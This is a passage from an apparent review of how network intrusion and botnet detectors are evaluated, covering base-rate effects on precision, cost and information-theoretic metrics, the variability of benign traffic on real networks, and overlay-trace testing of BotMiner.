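Extra benign traffic lowers a precision-recall curve because the precision formula includes π. It doesn't change an ROC curve, since TPR and FPR don't depend on π.

An ROC plot can still show precision if the evaluator adds a base rate, π. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, proved that all points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the plot's lower left corner. For a precision of 50%, the line's slope is (1 − π)/π. When 10% of units are malicious, the slope is 9 and a reader can easily see which part of the curve lies above the line. At π = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the slope is 49,999. On a plot ten centimetres wide, the region with at least 50% precision is at the left edge and at most two thousandths of a millimetre across.

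Arp, Quiring and colleagues give a milder example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). A detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1% has an ROC curve that looks excellent, but with one attack for every 100 benign cases, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, covering several kinds of detection, and found that more than half relied at least partly on measures unsuited to the task. Of the authors who answered their survey, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers.

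Switching to precision-recall curves does not help if the test set has an artificial share of attacks. Evaluators often balance a dataset by discarding benign records or duplicating malicious ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 flows, 10% were attacks, and the detector had a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a precision of 91%. If the evaluator discards benign flows at random until half the test set is malicious, precision rises to 99%. Precision would be 48% if attacks made up 1% of flows, and 8% if they made up 0.1%.

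Balancing the training data can help a model learn a rare class, but *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends correcting for imbalance only in that data. If the evaluator has already removed test records at random, TPR and FPR are still valid estimates, and anyone can recalculate precision from them using a more plausible π. This correction fails for a set like NSL-KDD, whose designers selected records by difficulty, which changed the error rates.

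Arp and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient for test sets with too many attacks. This coefficient measures the correlation between the true labels and the detector's predictions, using all four outcomes. It also depends on the base rate. For the CIC-IDS2017 example above, it is 0.996 on the benchmark and 0.16 at π = 2 × 10⁻⁵, with the same error rates.

To estimate precision at a low base rate, an evaluator can discard most of the attacks or keep them all and give each less weight. The evaluators in the study of hijacked agents tried both. At a base rate of 2%, the uncertainty interval was 2.46 times as wide when they discarded attacks as when they weighted them.

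### Putting a price on errors

Precision can't be the only goal. As Cárdenas and colleagues point out, a detector can maximise it by raising almost no alarms, and would then miss almost every attack. In 2001 John Gaffney and Jacob Ulvila proposed weighing the two kinds of error by their cost. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate the method. Let C be the cost of failing to respond to an attack divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. The expected cost per unit, measured in false alarms, is:

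cost = min{C·(1 − TPR)·π, (1 − FPR)·(1 − π)} + min{C·TPR·π, FPR·(1 − π)}

The first term covers units without an alarm. The operator can ignore them all and incur the cost of missed attacks, or respond to them all and incur the cost of responding to benign units. The second term covers units with an alarm in the same way. Taking the smaller cost in each term means that the operator makes the best decision, which may be to ignore the detector.

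Ulvila and Gaffney applied this to a detector resembling Columbia University's entry in the 1998 DARPA evaluation, with C = 500 and π = 6.52 × 10⁻⁵. The best setting had a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Its expected cost was about 0.009 per session, compared with 0.033 for ignoring every alarm. The detector is therefore worth using at this setting, even though its precision is only 24%.

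The cost model can also be used to test Axelsson's pessimism. Responding to an alarm has a lower expected cost than ignoring it when precision exceeds 1/(C + 1), which is 0.2% for C = 500. The site with 100 false alarms and two true ones should therefore investigate all 102, because investigating the false ones costs 100 units and missing two intrusions would cost 1,000. Axelsson thought that after that many false alarms "no one will care when the alarm goes off". Ulvila and Gaffney assume that the hundredth false alarm costs no more than the first and that every response is immediate and effective, whereas Axelsson expected a person who had seen 98 false alarms to stop checking alarms properly. If that happens, the effective detection rate drops and the calculation no longer holds.

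An evaluator needs C and π to use the method and usually has neither. Costs vary between organisations, which seldom share them. Even the base rate for the well-documented DARPA test is doubtful. Ulvila and Gaffney give it as 43 intrusion attempts in one day of 660,000 sessions. Lippmann and colleagues reported about 66,000 sessions a day, so 660,000 is about ten days' worth. The figure of 43 covers only denial-of-service attacks. Counting all 120 attacks in the test data would nearly triple the base rate, to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

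### Showing a range of base rates

Cárdenas and colleagues showed how an unknown base rate affects results instead of choosing one value. They plotted detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each base rate, and called the plot an intrusion detector operating characteristic. To draw it, an evaluator calculates the precision at each point of the ROC curve for every base rate of interest.

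The table below does this for one setting of the Columbia detector, which they used as their example (TPR 67.5%, FPR 2.76 × 10⁻⁴), and for the hypothetical CIC-IDS2017 detector (TPR 99.7%, FPR 7.5 × 10⁻⁴).

| Base rate | Precision, Columbia detector | Precision, CIC-IDS2017 example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
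| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 0.13% |

Someone who knows only that the base rate lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 can't tell whether most alarms will be true or almost all will be false. Reporting this uncertainty is more honest than giving a single figure, and it shows where a better estimate of the base rate would matter most.

The method still requires error rates measured on suitable traffic, and it assumes that these rates stay constant as the base rate changes. But attackers decide how often to attack, and they can also change the error rates by devising attacks that the detector misses or sending harmless packets that set off its rules. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore also calculated the worst result an attacker could cause within limits set by the evaluator, though they conceded that estimating those limits is not easy.

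### Information gained from an alarm

Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, objected that cost ratios are subjective. They wanted one number that depended only on the base rate and the two error rates. Let X be the truth about a unit (attack or benign) and Y the detector's output (alarm or no alarm). Their measure is:

C_ID = I(X;Y) / H(X) = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / H(X)

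H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about a unit before anyone sees the output:

H(X) = −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the detector's output. Subtracting it from the original uncertainty, H(X), gives the mutual information, I(X;Y). C_ID is I(X;Y) divided by H(X), so it measures the share of the original uncertainty that the detector removes, from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one.

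At a base rate of 10⁻⁵ with both error rates at 10%, C_ID is 0.14. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises it to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it only to 0.18. This agrees with Axelsson's conclusion that false alarms matter most when attacks are rare. C_ID gives more weight to misses than precision does, however. Gu and colleagues compare two detectors at the same base rate:

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | C_ID |
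|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.49% | 0.487 |
| Detector 2 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.70% | 0.337 |

They rate the first as clearly better. An operator might object that more than 99% of alarms are false in both cases, which is hard to guess from a C_ID of nearly 0.5.

A test on six hours of Georgia Tech web traffic with added attacks compared the signature detector Snort with PAYL, an anomaly detector based on byte frequencies in payloads. PAYL caught 10.6% of attack packets and Snort 1.2%, but PAYL's false-alarm rate was about a thousand times Snort's. C_ID was 0.033 for PAYL and 0.008 for Snort. C_ID therefore ranks PAYL higher, but an operator's choice should also depend on how many alarms the staff can handle, which C_ID doesn't measure.

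Cárdenas and colleagues showed that maximising C_ID is equivalent to minimising an expected cost in which the costs are logarithms of probabilities. At the best setting for the Columbia detector, this makes a missed attack about 59 times as costly as a false alarm, whereas Ulvila and Gaffney had used a ratio of 500. Evaluators who use C_ID do not have to choose a ratio, but only because the formula fixes one without regard to what the network protects.

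Calculating C_ID also requires the base rate. Gu and colleagues observe that an evaluator can measure it on labelled test data, but this gives the test set's base rate, not the deployment's. Their slides for the 2006 conference version, *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, list estimating the base rate and the unit of analysis among the remaining issues.

None of these proposals became standard. *Are Intrusion Detection Studies Evaluated Consistently?*, a literature review, identified 22 metrics in common use and found that evaluators rarely consider the tradeoffs between them.

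### An industrial detector at operational base rates

*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, first posted in August 2026) reports precision in the way this arithmetic requires. It presents a detector for industrial plants that combines a small neural network with a short decision tree to detect floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a network. Attacks made up 34% of the test cases from CIC-DDoS2019 and 97% of those from CICIoT23, both public benchmarks, whereas a plant's traffic is almost entirely benign.

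They first set the threshold so that the false-alarm rate on separate validation data did not exceed a budget of 1% or 0.1%. They then used the error rates on the test data to calculate precision at three values of the base rate π. They calculated the number of false alerts per unit of time as FPR × (1 − π) × r, where r is the number of decisions per unit of time. They set r to 340 flows a second, the rate that their test network sustained.

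| Benchmark | False-alarm budget | Precision at π = 0.1% | Precision at π = 1% | Precision at π = 5% | False alerts an hour at π = 1% | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 1% | 14% | 62% | 90% | 7,363 | 0.08% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 0.1% | 79% | 98% | 99.5% | 313 | 0.11% |
| CICIoT23 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 84% | 11,998 | 0.35% |
| CICIoT23 | 0.1% | 44% | 89% | 98% | 1,512 | 0.50% |

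With the looser budget, the detector's F1 score was above 99% on both benchmarks, yet the detector would raise two or three false alerts a second. The stricter budget removes most of these alerts and misses hardly any more attacks. Alemayehu and colleagues found that the choice of budget affects precision far more than the choice of model.

They checked the formula by resampling the test sets to the target base rates, drawing the attacks in contiguous blocks, and the results agreed to within 0.1 percentage points. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that the error rates would hold in a plant, because the resampled sets contain the same benign traffic as before.

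Those error rates are also less certain than they appear in the table. On CIC-DDoS2019, the false alerts came mostly from a few of the 17 files. When Alemayehu and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate at the 1% budget ran from 0.16% to 1.78%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that range corresponds to a precision between 5% and 38%. In another test, they set the neural network's threshold for 1% false alarms on one day's captures, and the network then flagged 45% of benign cases from another day. They attribute this mainly to a file whose records were in random order, so the result is weak evidence about changing traffic, but it shows how far a measured rate can be from the intended one.

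An average base rate is misleading for floods, because most flows may be malicious during a flood and none are in the weeks before it. Even if the average is 0.1%, nearly all alarms during the flood are true, and all alarms in the quiet weeks are false.

### Raising the base rate that a detector faces

Axelsson did not expect attacks to become common enough to solve the problem, and noted that a site attacked that often would have more serious problems. Designers can still change what the detector classifies and when a person sees an alarm.

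Grouping alarms by source address or time slot reduces the number that staff must read, but it may lower precision if true alarms cluster more than false ones, as in the example of ten-record events. Requiring several alarms from one source before notifying anyone, as Hynek and colleagues did for failed logins, is more selective. It does not help when a harmless program repeatedly triggers false alarms, and it misses attacks that cause only one alarm.

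*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long an operator should wait after a signal before acting on a suspected user. In simulations, a simplified version of this waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of signals.

A second detector can re-examine what the first one flags. Ulvila and Gaffney give the formulas for two independent detectors when the operator responds only if both raise an alarm. The detection rates multiply, and so do the false-alarm rates. One of their examples combines a detector with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with another at 50% and 6 × 10⁻⁴. At Axelsson's base rate of 20 malicious units in a million, the first detector alone has a precision of 37.5%, which becomes the base rate for the second. Together they have a false-alarm rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and a precision of 99.8%, but they catch only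 30% of attacks.

The gain depends heavily on the detectors making independent errors. Traffic that misleads one detector often misleads another that uses similar features. If the second detector wrongly confirmed 10% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 0.06%, precision would be 75%. With C = 500 and their DARPA base rate, Ulvila and Gaffney found that responding when either detector raised an alarm had a lower expected cost than waiting for both, because missed attacks were weighted so heavily.

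Finally, operators can limit a detector to traffic where attacks are more likely or would do more harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud by synthetic voice and video, recommends checking mainly high-value decisions for this reason, and reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. Suppose that 1% of the records at Axelsson's site come from its most exposed servers and contain half of the 20 malicious records. The base rate among these 10,000 records is 10⁻³. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³ and perfect detection, the detector raises ten true and ten false alarms a day, so precision rises from 2% to 50%. However, it misses the ten malicious records outside this subset. Its false-alarm rate may also rise, because exposed servers receive many harmless requests that resemble attacks.

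## Why benign traffic is hard to represent: the arguments of 2006 to 2010 and later measurements

Using a benchmark's error rates to calculate a detector's precision on another network assumes that the false-alarm rate will be about the same there. Two pairs of researchers, one in 2006 and one in 2010, argued that ordinary traffic varies too much to assume this safely, and that the field had hardly examined the assumption. They drew mostly on older traffic studies and experience. Since then, other researchers have published traffic recordings long enough to measure some of the variation directly.

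### Gates and Taylor's challenge

In her 1987 model of intrusion detection, Dorothy Denning assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses means using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal an intruder. Anomaly detectors rest on this premise, which Denning developed with the users of a single computer in mind. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) argued that researchers had applied it to whole networks almost unchanged. They listed nine assumptions behind published detectors and questioned each one using findings from earlier studies, but ran no experiments of their own.

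Several detectors relied on attacks being rare. On one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. A detector that groups similar connections and labels the smallest groups as attacks would label this scanning as normal. Scans are still very common. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2024) removed them from *CESNET-TimeSeries24*, a dataset of Czech academic traffic, because scans would have made up more than half of it.

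This shows how much the base rate depends on what counts as an attack, though it does not refute Axelsson's arithmetic. If scans count, most incoming connection attempts at the laboratory were malicious, and even a poor detector would have high precision. An operator who cares only about successful break-ins still faces a tiny base rate.

Another assumption was that attacks look unusual and that unusual traffic is malicious. Attackers can undermine the first half by shaping an attack to fall within a detector's blind spots. Gates and Taylor challenged the second half by citing a 1990 study of a computer science department's network, in which none of the anomalies was malicious. The causes were a storm of broadcast messages, a "babbling" machine, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project. In a 2005 study, researchers sorted the anomalies they could detect into eight classes,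 only four of them potentially malicious. The others included network outages, very large transfers between two machines, and flash crowds, which are sudden rushes of legitimate visitors to a site.

Anomaly detectors need attack-free training traffic, which hardly exists outside simulations. A detector trained on traffic that contains scans and worms learns to treat them as normal. One research group tried to clean its data by keeping only the kinds of connection that were common on three different days, assuming that attacks do not persist, but constant scanning would pass that filter. Taylor, who had helped prepare live traffic for an earlier detector, reported that the traffic needed a great deal of screening.

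Even clean training data may not suit another network. Roy Maxion and Kymie Tan had generated artificial data of varying regularity and found that regularity strongly affected a detector's performance. They warned against moving a detector to an environment much more or less regular than its training data. What counts as benign also varies by site. The military may forbid peer-to-peer file sharing on its network while a university allows it, so an alarm about file sharing can be true at one site and false at the other.

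Gates and Taylor recommended starting from particular malicious activities and identifying which of their traits would stand out, instead of looking for anomalies in general. They also proposed that researchers share one recording of real traffic, replace it every year, and publish what they find in it so that labels build up over time. They suggested treating legitimate traffic as the anomaly to detect, because unwanted traffic had become so common.

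### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had both worked on the traffic monitor now called Zeek. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), they asked why learned detectors were so rarely used, even though machine learning had succeeded at recommending products, filtering spam and translating text. Almost all detectors in operation still relied on descriptions of known attacks.

Sommer and Paxson began by comparing anomaly detection with classification. A classifier needs only enough examples of each class to find a boundary between them, whereas an anomaly detector needs a nearly perfect model of normal traffic, because any benign activity missing from the model will cause an alarm. They concluded that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding new ones, although new attacks were the main reason for using anomaly detection. Training a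 classifier instead avoids the need for a nearly perfect model, but benign traffic is still hard to represent. The classifier fits its boundary to the benign traffic in its training data, and unfamiliar benign traffic can fall on either side.

Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in other fields. A missed attack can lead to serious damage, and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. By contrast, a shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, and a spam filter can let some spam through as long as it rarely discards real mail. Checking a suspected intrusion is also much harder than proofreading a machine translation.

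A detector reports that traffic is abnormal, but the analyst then has to work out whether it is an attack and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. A Stanford University lecture on their paper gave the example of an account with 10,000 failed logins. Someone may be guessing the password, or the owner may have changed it and forgotten to update a script. Measuring the deviation more accurately does not show which explanation is right. An alert such as "HTTP traffic of host did not match profile" gives the analyst even less information.

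Their fourth point was that even the most basic properties of traffic vary, including the capacity in use, connection length and the mix of applications. Large bursts are normal. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier figures but hides short events.

Finally, researchers lack good data for testing intrusion detectors, whereas machine translation researchers could use the European Union's published documents, which exist in many languages. Anonymising a network recording may remove the features that a detector needs, and the designers of a simulation have to reproduce the variety of real traffic without a full description of it. Attackers also adapt to a detector, so evaluators have to account for changing attacks, a problem that does not arise with product recommenders.

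Despite these obstacles, Sommer and Paxson still saw a place for machine learning. They recommended that designers first define a threat model: the kind of network, the attackers' skill and resources, the harm a missed attack would do, and the likelihood that attackers will try to evade the detector. Designers should then choose a narrow set of attacks and explain why the chosen features would reveal them. A detector of attacks on web applications, for example, can measure the length and the mix of characters of the values that visitors submit, because an attempt to overflow a program's memory needs a long value and an attempt to reach forbidden files uses many dots and slashes. By contrast, a designer who flags unusual byte frequencies in any packet assumes without reason that attacks have unusual bytes.

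Sommer and Paxson considered real traffic from a large network, and ideally from several networks, the best test data. If privacy rules prevent an operator from sharing recordings, researchers can send the operator their software and receive only the results. Sommer and Paxson also urged researchers to examine individual detections and false alarms to find out what the detector had responded to. Researchers cannot learn this from a score alone, as the artefacts in the DARPA data had shown.

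### Benign activity that resembles an attack

Some harmless activity is hard for any detector to classify because its flow records look like those of an attack. The traffic often does not contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

| Benign activity | Attack it resembles | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A script keeps logging in with an old password | Password guessing | When the account's owner changed the password |
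| A nightly backup goes to an outside storage company | Theft of data | Whether the organisation uses that company |
| The security team scans its own machines for weaknesses | An intruder looking for further targets | The scanner's address and schedule |
| A laboratory moves a large set of measurements | A flood meant to overwhelm the network | The research group's plans |
| A news story sends many readers to one website | A distributed denial-of-service attack | The news story |

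Large scientific transfers are a daily problem on research networks. Shariff and Ramamurthy (2026), in *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks*, studied ten routers of Internet2, a network that connects American research institutions, over 57 days. They note that a single scientific workflow can fill a 100-gigabit link for hours. The largest 1% of flows carried more than 80% of the data. Because machines start much of the traffic, it fell by only about 15% overnight, compared with the 50% to 70% that they give as typical of commercial networks.

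Networks also differ in how their traffic bursts. Traffic that people generate on commercial networks tends to be self-similar, meaning it looks bursty whether one counts packets by the second or by the hour. Shariff and Ramamurthy cite earlier work that did not find this pattern on Internet2, where a few enormous flows dominate. A simulation that sends packets at a steady average rate reproduces neither kind of traffic.

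The ten routers also differed greatly in traffic volume, even though they belong to one network. The Dallas router recorded 380 times as many flows as the Boston router, partly because the Boston recording was shorter. Per hour of data, Dallas still handled about 230 times as many flows. A single fixed limit on flows per hour would therefore not work for all ten sites.

### Two and a half years on a Czech network

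The longest public measurements come from CESNET3, a network that connects Czech universities, schools, hospitals and offices and serves about half a million people a day. Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026), in *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, recorded 995 days of traffic from 285 institutions, ending in June 2026. For each address, the dataset gives totals and averages over ten-minute periods, such as the number of flows and bytes, but no individual flows or attack labels. Researchers can use it to study how ordinary activity varies over time, but not to measure a detector's false-alarm rate.

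Koumar and colleagues found that the yearly cycle in traffic was stronger than the daily and weekly cycles that many tests allow for. They removed the long-term trend and measured how much of the remaining variation each cycle explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.83 for the yearly cycle and between 0.34 and 0.49 for the weekly one. The yearly figure may be too high, because the recording contains each date only two or three times and the fitted cycle can therefore absorb some irregular variation. They also compared successive years at two institutions. The university's pattern repeated closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but the office network showed no comparable match.

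The academic calendar also affected institutions differently. Across the whole network, daily traffic was about a third lower in the summer recess than on a teaching weekday, but this average mostly reflected six institutions that accounted for half of all traffic. Few institutions were close to it. About 33% fell below half of their term-time traffic, only 16% kept between 50% and 90% of it, and 35% stayed level or rose. The two largest increases were in the health sector. Some networks with many servers were also busier in the recess, because staff schedule maintenance and large computations for when users are away.

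A detector trained on less than a year of this traffic lacks data for a full set of holidays, so it will raise an alarm when traffic drops at Christmas unless someone sets it to ignore the date. Koumar and colleagues used other years to calculate the expected traffic for each day, then measured departures from it in units of typical variation. Christmas and the summer recess departed by only 0.5 to 1.2 units. Two events still stood out, neither of them an attack: a partial failure of the recording equipment, at about 3.0 units, and a change in how a university Wi-Fi service assigned addresses, at about 5.6. The method removed predictable false alarms, but someone still had to explain the remaining anomalies.

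The Wi-Fi change also shows that an address does not reliably identify a person or a machine. On a busy campus network, several devices may use the same address in one day. A detector that builds a profile for each address then mixes the behavior of unrelated users.

Traffic also changed from one year to the next in ways that could not be predicted from the calendar. Among 3,541 addresses and groups of addresses with enough data, 83% had a significantly different distribution of flow counts in the second year. With many observations, even small changes can be statistically significant, but the average daily flow count fell by about a quarter. On one subnet, the number of flows rose about tenfold between April and July 2023, and 99.5% of the excess came from a single address that had not appeared before and did not return. The anonymised data don't show whether the cause was a new service,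 a faulty program or something malicious.

Koumar and colleagues then tested how quickly a model of normal traffic goes out of date. They trained a forecasting model on the first year and ran it for 20 months on 40 busy series without retraining. Its median percentage error, on a measure with a maximum of 200%, rose from 25.5% to 123.9%. When they retrained the same kind of model every 30 days, its error stayed near 29.5%. Without retraining, a detector that raises an alarm when traffic departs from the forecast would have to tolerate much larger departures or raise more false alarms. But with retraining, an attack that lasts for weeks can become part of the new baseline.

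Real networks may nevertheless share properties that a testbed can copy. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann, 2021) compared traffic from an Australian internet provider with traffic from an engineering faculty at the University of Queensland. Most of the nine features it examined, including flow duration, flow size and packet size, had similar distributions on the two networks but different distributions in three synthetic benchmarks.

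The comparison covered only one day from each network. The researchers used their own detection software and advice from the administrators to choose periods without anomalies. This was a sensible way to exclude attacks, but it may also have excluded unusual benign traffic. Two networks can have similar overall distributions of flow size and still differ in the few machines that cause most false alarms.

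### A low average and a few bad hosts

A network's false-alarm rate is a weighted average over its machines. Write w_h for the share of benign flows that come from host h, and FPR_h for that host's own false-alarm rate:

FPR = Σ w_h × FPR_h

A hypothetical network has 1,000 machines, each with 1,000 benign flows a day. A detector wrongly flags one flow in 100,000 on 995 of the machines. It wrongly flags 20% of flows on the other five, which are a backup server, a vulnerability scanner, a monitoring system and two machines that run scripts with old passwords.

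| | Benign flows a day | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 ordinary machines | 995,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 5 unusual machines | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| Whole network | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 |

No machine would have a false-alarm rate close to the 0.1% average. An ordinary user would cause a false alarm about once in 100 days, while each unusual machine would cause 200 a day. If a testbed simulated only ordinary users, the same detector's false-alarm rate would be 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

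A large number of flows does not make the estimate reliable, because the useful sample size is closer to five, the number of unusual machines, than to a million. If an evaluator treated the million flows as independent, the statistical uncertainty in the average would be only about 6%. But a similar network might have two unusual machines or eight, which would put the rate anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%.

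The operator could exempt the five machines, which would cut the daily false alarms to ten. That may be reasonable for a scanner with a fixed schedule. It is riskier for a backup server, which attracts intruders because it holds copies of the organisation's data. Setting a separate threshold for each machine, or for each group of similar machines, keeps some protection. But this requires enough history for each machine or group, and the threshold for an erratic machine may have to be so high that the detector misses real attacks there.

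Weighting by traffic can also hide a high false-positive rate at a small site. Suppose a hospital produces 0.1% of a network's benign flows and the detector wrongly flags 20% of the hospital's flows. This adds only 0.02 percentage points to the network's average false-positive rate, although the hospital's staff would find the detector unusable. Reporting the rate for each host or site alongside the average would reveal the problem.

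### Splitting the "normal" class

Most benchmark datasets divide attacks into several classes but put all benign traffic into one. In *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, Wilkinson and Thomson (2025) examined whether the benign class contains distinct groups and whether labelling them would help a classifier. They used NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, a synthetic benchmark from Australia.

Wilkinson and Thomson applied two clustering methods, which group similar records without using labels. HDBSCAN looks for dense regions of records and leaves scattered ones ungrouped. Mean Shift moves each record step by step towards the densest region nearby and groups those that end up in the same place. They then trained some random forests with the original labels and others with the benign class split into these groups. They merged the benign groups again before scoring, so that confusing one kind of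 benign traffic with another did not count as an error.

| Dataset | HDBSCAN groups | Mean Shift groups | Accuracy, one benign class | Accuracy, split benign class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 4 | 5 | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| NSL-KDD | 3 | 75 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 6 | 35 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Splitting the benign class did not improve accuracy on any dataset, and on NSL-KDD the F1 score fell slightly, from 82.3% to 80.4%. The benign traffic did appear to contain different groups, because the two clustering methods agreed moderately well and, in UNSW-NB15, the classifier relied on different features to recognise different groups. However, one of those features was the time-to-live value, which had been an artefact in the DARPA data.

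The number of groups depends heavily on the clustering settings. Wilkinson and Thomson required at least 10,000 records in an HDBSCAN group, and smaller minimums produced far more groups. Their CIC-IDS2017 sample had about 56,000 benign flows, so an activity needed roughly 18% of them to form its own group, far more than a nightly backup or a misconfigured script would produce. Mean Shift did separate small groups, many with less than 0.01% of the records.

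The extra labels may also have failed to help because a random forest can already assign several separate regions of the data to one class without a different label for each. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy was so high that there was almost no room for improvement. The experiment provides little evidence about benign activity that is missing from a dataset, because dividing the recorded traffic doesn't add the missing activity.

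### Aggregation, narrower tasks and use in products

Designers can make benign traffic look more regular by choosing what to measure. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reviews studies that replaced raw counts with entropy, which here measures how evenly traffic is spread over addresses or ports. When a network becomes busier, its packet count rises, but the mix of ports may hardly change. A flood aimed at one port concentrates traffic there, so entropy drops sharply. One of the studies confirmed that entropy was an effective indicator on several operational networks.

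Aggregation over time helps in a similar way. In the Czech data, the median address was active in only 4.6% of ten-minute periods, and such a sparse series is difficult to forecast. Daily totals had far fewer gaps. However, an attack of one or two flows is too small to notice in a day's total, so aggregation works for detecting floods and large scans but not a break-in that generates little traffic.

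Combining the traffic of many machines doesn't always make it more predictable either. On the Czech subnet, the total data volume of 135 addresses showed no repeating yearly pattern, because a few large transfers could dominate any week. The volume grew by 277% in four and a half years, but by only 26% when two of the addresses were excluded. Flow counts were more predictable than byte counts.

Better forecasts are another option. On the Internet2 routers, Shariff and Ramamurthy found that a neural network called TiDE reduced the typical error by 30% to 42% compared with older methods, though its median percentage error was still about 60%. They argue that the improvement would prevent false alarms during scientific transfers, but they measured only forecast error, not alarms or detected attacks. In some experiments, they removed the most unusual 1% of hours from the training data to keep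 attacks out of the baseline. By their own account, such hours can be legitimate transfers, which the model then has less chance to learn.

Narrowing the task reduces the variety of traffic that a detector must handle. The password-guessing detector of Hynek and colleagues covers only SSH logins, so it never has to classify web browsing, video calls or backups over other protocols. The narrow scope also made it practical to find the automated logins that an earlier method had misclassified and add them to the training data.

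It is harder to establish whether such methods succeed in products. *Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life?* (Security Boulevard, 2018) gives one practitioner's long-held impression, without figures, that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or operationally, apart from small achievements such as finding port scans. In 2022, Rimmer and fellow academics described AI-powered traffic analysis as "becoming ubiquitous", also without figures, and observed that intrusion detectors still regularly raise false alarms after 40 years of research.

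The two accounts are compatible, because a product can use a learned model for one narrow task, or combine the model's score with signatures and other evidence, without relying on a general model of normal traffic. Widespread use shows that organisations find such products worth having, but not what share of their alarms is correct.

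## Botnet detectors tested on mixed recordings, 2008 to 2014

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has infected with malicious software and controls over the internet. The infected computers, called bots, get instructions from a command server or from one another, for example to send spam, scan for new victims or flood a website with traffic.

A single flow rarely reveals a bot, because a bot fetching its orders can look like ordinary chat or web traffic. A machine's behaviour over a whole day is better evidence, especially if other machines behave the same way. Staff also deal with infections one machine at a time, by disconnecting the infected computer and cleaning it. Most botnet detectors therefore classify hosts rather than flows, and their test results depend on which infected and clean hosts the evaluator includes.

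### Mixing two recordings

Evaluators can't ethically infect the users of a working network, so most botnet researchers of this period used an overlay trace, a mixture of attack traffic from one place and benign traffic from another. They made it in four steps:

1. Run bots in a closed laboratory network, or record them on honeypots, which are machines set up to attract infections.
2. Record benign traffic, usually on the researchers' own campus.
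3. Replace the bots' addresses with addresses from the campus network, either unused ones or, more often, those of real machines.
4. Merge the two recordings.

Brauckhoff, Wagner and May (2008), in *FLAME*, offered a tool for similar work, which injects hand-made anomalies into recorded traffic.

In *BotMiner*, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues (2008) tested a detector of the same name on mixed recordings. It groups machines by how they communicate and, separately, by their suspicious activity. For the first grouping, it collects each machine's flows to the same outside address and port over a day, then clusters machines with similar flows per hour, packets per flow, bytes per packet and bytes per second. For the second, an adapted version of the signature detector Snort logs scans, spam, program downloads and attempts to break into other machines. BotMiner flags machines that appear together in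 both kinds of group, or in groups for two kinds of suspicious activity. Either kind of evidence alone would cause many false alarms, since file-sharing programs also communicate in regular patterns and many harmless machines download programs.

The benign traffic came from ten days on the network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007. The bots came from eight recordings:

| Recording | Origin | Length | Bots | Bots detected |
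|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot | Modified bot code in a virtual network | 24 hours | 4 | 4 |
| Sdbot | Modified bot code in a virtual network | 9 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Spybot | Modified bot code in a virtual network | 32 minutes | 4 | 3 |
| HTTP-1 | Imitation based on published descriptions | 3.6 hours | 4 | 4 |
| HTTP-2 | Imitation based on published descriptions | 19 hours | 4 | 4 |
| IRC-N | Real botnet, captured in 2004 | 7 minutes | 259 | 258 |
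| Storm | Honeypots | 24 hours | 13 | 13 |
| Nugache | Honeypots | 24 hours | 82 | 82 |

To test BotMiner, Gu and colleagues added one botnet at a time to the second day of campus traffic. They gave each bot the address of a different, randomly chosen campus machine, so each chosen machine showed both its user's traffic and a bot's. On the campus traffic alone, BotMiner wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day, at most about 1% of the clients.

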